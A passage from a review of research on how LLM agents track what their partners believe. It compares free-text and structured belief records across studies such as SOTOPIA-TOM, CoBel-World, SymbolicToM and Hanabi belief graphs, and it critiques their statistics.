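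But BEDA's inference problem is much easier than diagnosing a misconception. The researchers gave the system the list of statements and trained its networks on conversations labelled with the correct beliefs. The networks mostly had to judge which true facts the partner knew. An ordering agent has no list that includes "reads dates month first", and no labelled conversations with its partner. The language models were also old (the most recent was GPT-4.1-nano), and a stronger model may not need a program to choose its facts.

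### Whom to tell what

When more than two agents talk, each must also decide who should hear what. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents, who can write to everyone or send private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The personnel officer knows that one employee is on protected leave but must not reveal this. Each agent sees its own facts, rules about sharing them, a guide to which role is likely to know what, and the messages it receives.

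A language model scores agents on whether they share the right facts with the right people, ask the right person for what they need, get the information quickly and keep secrets. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four scores, so a very low score on one pulls it down.

YS and colleagues compared four ways of prompting six models. The first was a plain prompt. The second made the agent think about its progress and possible leaks before each message, but not about the other agents' minds. In the third, ToM-Coach, a separate model call analysed at every turn what the others knew and wanted. In the fourth, ToM-Belief, the agent kept a running record of what they knew and wanted and updated it as messages arrived.

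Both methods that modelled the other agents beat the plain prompt with every model. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.15 to 0.32 with ToM-Coach and 0.40 with ToM-Belief, compared with 0.28 for thinking about progress and leaks. GPT-5 scored 0.53 with the plain prompt and 0.62 with ToM-Coach, the best result in the study. Across all models, the share of scenarios with at least one privacy violation fell from 30.9% with the plain prompt to 12.8% with ToM-Coach.

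Thinking about progress and leaks helped less, so extra reasoning alone probably doesn't account for the whole gain. But ToM-Belief's record also lists what the agent has already shared and what it still needs to find out. That list could help an agent even if its notes on the other agents were wrong, and the study didn't measure how accurate those notes were.

Asking questions was the weakest skill throughout. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for asking the right agent the right question ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, while scores for sharing information ranged from 0.44 to 0.78. The instructions listed what each agent could share, but each agent had to work out what to ask. Conversations averaged about 18 rounds, but agents learned almost nothing new after the fourth. A partner's misconception might not be apparent by then, and an agent that has stopped asking useful questions is unlikely to discover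 it later.

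## Structured belief records against free text

MindForge and ToM-Belief both keep a written record of what the partner believes. Such a record can be free text or something more structured, such as fixed fields, logical statements or a graph. The choice could affect how accurately an agent infers a misconception, how long it remembers it and how well it acts on it.

### One misconception in four forms

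Suppose the supplier has promised one part for 03/04 and another for 05/06, meaning 3 April and 5 June. The booking agent writes, "The part arrives on 4 March." The ordering agent corrects the date, and the booking agent replies, "Understood, 3 April. The second part comes on 6 May." The ordering agent might record the following after each message.

| Form | After the first message | After the second message |
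|---|---|---|
| Free text | The booking agent expects the part on 4 March. It may be reading dates month first. | The booking agent has accepted 3 April but expects the second part on 6 May. It is probably reading dates month first. |
| Fixed fields | Part 1: 4 March. Date order: month first? | Part 1: 3 April. Part 2: 6 May. Date order: month first. |
| Logical statements | Ordering BELIEVES (booking BELIEVES (part 1 ARRIVES 4 March)) | Ordering BELIEVES (booking BELIEVES (part 1 ARRIVES 3 April)); ordering BELIEVES (booking BELIEVES (part 2 ARRIVES 6 May)) |
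| Graph | In the booking agent's graph, an arrow marked "arrives" runs from part 1 to 4 March | The arrow from part 1 now runs to 3 April, and a new one runs from part 2 to 6 May |

With free text, the model rewrites its summary of the partner's beliefs after each message. It can note a doubt or guess at the cause of a belief, but it can also drop a detail for no reason. With fixed fields, the model fills in named slots, and each new value replaces the old one. An empty slot makes an omission easy to see, but a belief about date order, for example, has a slot only if the designer included one.

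The last two rows list the dates the booking agent expects, but not the faulty rule. After the correction, they no longer show even the first error. The ordering agent could add a statement such as "booking USES month-first dates", but only if its language has a term for that.

### Updating logical statements

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, introduced CoBel-World, a system for agents that move objects around a simulated house. Its belief language has three kinds of expression:

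s ::= ⟨entity, PREDICATE, entity⟩ or ⟨entity, PROPERTY, value⟩

b⁰ ::= nᵢ BEL s

b¹ ::= nᵢ BEL (nⱼ BEL s)

Here, s is a state of the world, b⁰ is agent nᵢ's own belief about s, and b¹ is nᵢ's belief about what another agent, nⱼ, believes. For example, if Bob writes "I found an apple in the bedroom", Alice records "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom".

Before starting a task, the agents agree on templates for these statements. Alice proposes some, such as "?agentA BELIEVE ?agentB BELIEVE ?object IN ?room", and revises them until Bob accepts them. The prompts tell both agents not to go beyond the task description. The agents therefore cannot record a misconception that nobody foresaw, just as a Bayesian listener assigns no probability to one missing from its list of candidates.

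One model call extracts what the agent itself can learn from the dialogue. Another infers what the partner can learn from it and what the partner plans to do. Further calls predict both agents' next plans, and the agent sends a message only if it expects a serious conflict, such as both of them searching the same room. This cut the text the agents exchanged by 64 to 79% compared with the rival system that used the least. But when a partner writes less, an agent restricted to dialogue has less evidence of what that partner believes.

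Wang and colleagues modelled the procedure on a Bayesian filter, which updates beliefs about a changing world:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The agent starts with a probability b(s) for each state s. It predicts the next state using T, the probability that s becomes s′ after the agents take actions a, and then updates its belief using O, the probability of observing o′ after that change. CoBel-World replaces both steps with prompts, and its statements carry no probabilities, so a guess and a certainty look the same in the record.

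### Updating a graph

An earlier system, SymbolicToM, keeps a separate graph for each character in a written story, and one for each nested belief, such as what Bob thinks Alice believes. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain the system in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* with a story in which Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob then moves the celery to a box.

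For each new sentence, the program finds the arrows that the sentence contradicts. It prompts a language model for the resulting situation ("The celery is in the box") and adds this to a graph of the true situation. It then works out who was present, updates those characters' graphs and deletes the outdated arrows. Alice was absent, so the celery stays in the basket in her graph and in Bob's graph of her beliefs. To find out where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program selects Bob's graph of her beliefs, retrieves the sentences it was built from and prompts a model with the plain question "Where is the celery?"

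This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, a collection of such stories, by 38 percentage points to 92%. The program does most of the theory of mind, since the model only has to answer a factual question about a few selected sentences. The number of graphs also grows quickly, because n characters with beliefs nested m deep require nᵐ graphs, or 25 for five characters and a depth of two.

SymbolicToM is poorly suited to misconceptions because it assumes that characters correctly understand whatever they witness. It can represent a booking agent that never received the supplier's message, but not one that received it and misread the date.

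Dynamic belief graphs take a different approach. In Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, the points of the graph are beliefs, each with a probability, and the links show which beliefs strengthen or weaken each other. The researchers modelled people deciding whether to flee a wildfire, using six yes-or-no beliefs such as "my home is in danger". The probability of a particular combination of beliefs b is

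P(b) ∝ exp( Σᵢ φᵢ(bᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ φᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ) )

The score φᵢ reflects the support for belief i on its own, and φᵢⱼ reflects how well beliefs i and j go together. Six beliefs have 64 possible combinations, so a program can add up the probabilities of all combinations that contain a given belief.

When new information arrives, the method prompts a language model twice about each belief, once supposing that the person already held it and once supposing that they did not. Trained functions then compute new scores from the average of the two sets of activations. The average is weighted by the belief's previous probability, so uncertainty about the earlier estimate carries over into the new one.

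A link between two beliefs in a graph lets evidence for one change the probability of the other. Let A be "the booking agent reads dates month first" and B be "the booking agent expects the second part on 6 May". Suppose A has a score of 0, B has a score of −1, and the link adds 2 when both are true. The probability of A is then 0.73 and that of B is 0.61. If a message from the booking agent raises B's score to 2, the probability of B rises to 0.97 and that of A to 0.87, although the message doesn't mention date formats. Without the link, the probability of A would be 0.50 both before and after the message. Such a graph can represent a faulty rule behind several errors, but someone still has to add that rule to the graph.

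### The case for structure, and the risk of false records

One argument for structured records is that they remain available after the conversation has become too long for the model to read or use well. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three GPT-4 agents searched five rooms for bombs and defused them. When each agent remembered only the previous two rounds, the team needed 28.3 rounds on average. When each also kept a written description of what it knew about the rooms and bombs, the team needed 12.3.

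That description was text in a suggested format, and it covered the task rather than the teammates' beliefs. It was also compared with keeping no record, so the result supports keeping a record more than structuring one. This fits Şenol's finding that a verified summary of the current state improved accuracy in long dialogues.

However, the summaries in Şenol's study were correct, and false entries persist just as true ones do. In one CoBel-World run, Alice told Bob that she would continue exploring the office "and transport objects to the bed". The system recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office, although her message didn't say so. The model had linked two nouns from the same sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors affect what the agents do next.

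How much harm this does depends on how often the agent corrects its record. Suppose that in each round a correct entry becomes wrong with probability e, and a wrong entry becomes correct with probability c. Over many rounds, the share of wrong entries approaches

e / (e + c)

If e is 0.02 and c is 0.18, a tenth of the entries end up wrong. If the agent starts trusting its record and stops rereading the messages, c might fall to 0.02, and half the entries would end up wrong even though the agent extracts information as carefully as before. Free text can preserve errors too, but wording such as "may be reading dates month first" marks the entry as something to check.

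A structured record should also help an agent keep its partner's beliefs apart from its own. If the ordering agent records 3 April for the part and records that the booking agent believes 4 March, a simple program can detect the disagreement. Such a check might have helped the MindForge expert when it wrote that its partner "knows" an axe is necessary, provided the expert's own record held the correct belief.

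Labels cannot stop an agent from recording its own beliefs as its partner's, though. An agent that assumes its partner shares its knowledge will make the same assumption when it fills in the fields. The error is then harder to detect because the entry looks like something the agent learned about its partner.

The last argument for structured records is that people and programs can inspect them. Wang and colleagues used their logs to trace failures to particular steps, such as extracting a belief or choosing an action. But a well-formed entry can still be false, so an inspector also needs the evidence behind it. SymbolicToM stores each arrow with the sentence it came from. If CoBel-World did the same, anyone checking the entry about the bed could see that Alice's message did not support it.

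A definite entry in a belief record can hide an ambiguity in the story, even when the source is at hand. In one ToMi story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. The official answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. Sclar and colleagues found that 80% of people agreed when a hat was moved to a box, but only 20% agreed when an apple was moved to a pantry. Readers probably assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen the apple arrive. An arrow from "apple" to "basket" doesn't show that most people read the story differently.

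### Small differences in task completion

A higher task score can come from better inference, better memory or better use of beliefs. In another CoBel-World failure, Alice had last seen Bob in an office that was not fully explored, and she went to explore it anyway. She chose the wrong action even though her information about Bob was sound.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the format matters by replacing CoBel-World's logical statements with ordinary language. With GPT-4o, the agents then needed 55 steps to finish the household tasks instead of 52. This difference is about twice the standard deviation between repeated runs of the full system, so it may be real, but it is small. When the researchers kept the logical statements but removed belief updating and prediction, the agents needed 68 steps. Reasoning about the partner therefore mattered much more than the form of the record. The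 agents also saw the rooms around them, and the researchers did not score the accuracy of the agents' beliefs about each other.

Lica and colleagues made a similar comparison in Minecraft, replacing MindForge's BigToM record with a two-step prompt inspired by "Think Twice", a method by Alex Wilf and colleagues. A model using that method first describes a situation from someone else's perspective and then answers, without filling in a template. Both versions of MindForge therefore included perspective-taking. The table shows the share of trials in which the weak agent completed its task.

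| Task and record | No conversation | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft a pickaxe, structured | 20% | 33% | 41% | 45% |
| Craft a pickaxe, unstructured | 20% | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Mine iron, structured | 41% | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Mine iron, unstructured | 41% | 50% | 54% | 58% |

In the final results of Lica and colleagues' study, structured records led to 11 successes against 10 for free text on the pickaxe task, and 15 against 14 on the iron task, with the study's usual 24 trials per condition. They describe the advantage of structure as meaningful, but one extra success in each task is no evidence of a difference. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would have taken more than 2,000 trials per condition.

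### Records that improve the choice of action

Structure has a clearer effect when the beliefs are correct and the agent only has to use them. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. They built belief graphs from the game state, not from dialogue, so the agents were in effect given the beliefs and did not have to infer them.

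Sun and colleagues tested six game positions. In five of them, the models did so well without a graph that it could not help. In the sixth, a partner gives a hint about a card that the player must not play yet, and the correct move is to wait. Working this out requires second-order reasoning, because the player has to consider what the partner thinks the player knows. A weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, chose correctly at these rates:

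| Graph in the prompt | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| Correct | 80% |
| None | 10% |
| Outdated | 12.5% |
| Corrupted | 4.2% |

The study reports 20 trials per condition, but the last two percentages fit 24 trials better, with three correct moves and one correct move respectively. With either number of trials, the benefit of a correct graph is far too large to be due to chance. The corrupted graph removed that benefit, but with so few trials it was not clearly worse than having no graph. The outdated graph was just as unhelpful, which is a concern for any agent whose partner may change its mind during a conversation.

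A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got this position right only about 20% of the time, whatever graph was in its prompt. It reached 100% when a program used the graph to search for good moves and made the model choose from a ranked list of three. Across all six positions, the model chose correctly in 100% of trials with the ranked list and 67% with a random list, so the ranking itself mattered. There seem to have been about five trials per position in each condition, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The gain is in the choice of action, and the program handled much of that task by calculating where each move would lead.

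Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, rejected the correct recommendation in 18 of 20 trials when it received the ranked list but could still choose any move. It seemed to use a graph that only described beliefs more readily. It chose correctly in 10 of 10 trials with a correct graph, 6 of 10 with no graph, and 4 of 10 with a misleading graph.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a misleading graph is worse than none and give a p-value of 0.011. But that value fits the comparison between the correct graph, with ten successes, and the misleading one, with four. Agents with no graph succeeded six times, and chance would produce a gap as large as six against four about two times in three. Even so, if models tend to accept a description of beliefs as fact, an agent that extracts a belief wrongly may not question the error later.

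The benefits were also less certain over whole games. Llama's average score rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 25 with a belief graph, but each condition had only ten games, so the difference could be due to chance. Games did last longer with the graph, averaging 36.7 turns instead of 22.8.

Yin and colleagues compare the formats more directly. In their scheduling tasks, they gave the model each agent's correct beliefs about the calendars, either as text or in symbols. Since the beliefs were correct in both versions, any difference must come from how well the model read and used them. The table shows how many of 335 plans were optimal.

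| Model | Beliefs as text | Beliefs in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 177 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 280 | 302 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 259 | 283 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 335 | 335 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 261 | 283 |

Symbols helped four models by about 7 to 10 percentage points and made little or no difference to the other two. The researchers ran each condition once, and the 335 plans came from only 67 stories, so the smaller gains are uncertain. A calendar with sixteen slots and a cost for each also suits symbols well. The format made almost no difference on the household questions, whose answers were already in the prompt.

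### Belief accuracy in two formats

Yin and colleagues also tested whether structure helps a model infer beliefs. For the household tasks, they gave the models the same history of events either as prose or as structured data. In a separate test, they added to the prose a list of the object locations each person had seen or heard about. Some of those locations were out of date, so the model still had to work out what the person currently believed.

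The table below gives accuracy on all 2,852 beliefs and on the 247 that were false because the person had missed a change.

| Model | All beliefs, prose | All beliefs, structured | False beliefs, prose | False beliefs, structured | False beliefs, prose plus list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 38.6% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 63.6% | 40.5% | 43.3% | 81.0% |
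| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 97.2% |

The structured history made the two smallest models about 11 percentage points less accurate overall and changed the others' scores by less than 3 points. The small models lost accuracy mostly on cases where a person didn't know where an object was. Qwen3.5-4B recognised 52% of these cases with prose but only 17% with structured data. Claude improved on the same cases, from 48% to 64%.

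Structure did not reliably help with false beliefs, which matter most for finding a partner's mistakes. Two models improved slightly, one stayed the same and three got worse, including Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol. The list of what each person had learned helped every model and doubled Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy. Specifying who had received which information evidently helped more than structuring the events.

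This comparison concerns the format of the input, not of a record that an agent writes and updates. The models also read the full log of events, and the researchers compiled the list correctly. An agent limited to dialogue would have to infer much of that list from its partner's messages and could get parts of it wrong. In the scheduling tasks, where messages told agents about calendar changes, structured histories again had mixed effects. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 18.9% of the agents' complete sets of beliefs with structured data and 10.7% with prose, while Claude scored 97.7% and 100%. These percentages come from slightly different sets of stories.

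Chen and colleagues compared the belief accuracy of their dynamic belief graph with that of free-text methods, though not under equal conditions. They tested five language models on three collections of short stories. The graph was more accurate than the "Think Twice" prompt in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, and more accurate than asking the model directly in the same number. On BigToM stories with Qwen3-8B, for example, the graph scored 94.9%, direct questions 83.0% and "Think Twice" 61.5%.

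But Chen and colleagues trained the graph system to predict actions and did not train the two prompting methods, so the advantage could come from the training rather than the graph. Their wildfire study gives this some support, because removing the links between beliefs, or the influence of earlier beliefs, made little difference to how well the system inferred each belief on its own. Removing them mainly made the system worse at reproducing which beliefs tended to occur together. The system inferred beliefs from accounts of what residents had observed, with no dialogue. With Qwen3-8B, the correlations between the inferred beliefs and what residents later reported in surveys ranged from 0.18 to 0.41 across the six beliefs.

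In their 2023 study of bomb-defusing teams, Li and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. They asked agents whether a teammate knew about the result of an action, and human annotators judged the answers. The agents answered more accurately when they kept a written record of the task than when they kept none, so better memory could again explain the improvement.

None of these studies has one model keep both kinds of record during the same dialogue and then scores each against the partner's actual beliefs. A fair test would give both records the same content, including the attributed belief, the evidence for it, the model's confidence and any suspected rule. Researchers could then ask the model to predict the partner's wrong answers, first from the record alone and then from the record and the dialogue together. The first score would show how much the model had recorded correctly, and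 the second whether the record helps beyond rereading the dialogue. Researchers could also plant one false entry in each record and count how many rounds the model takes to remove it.
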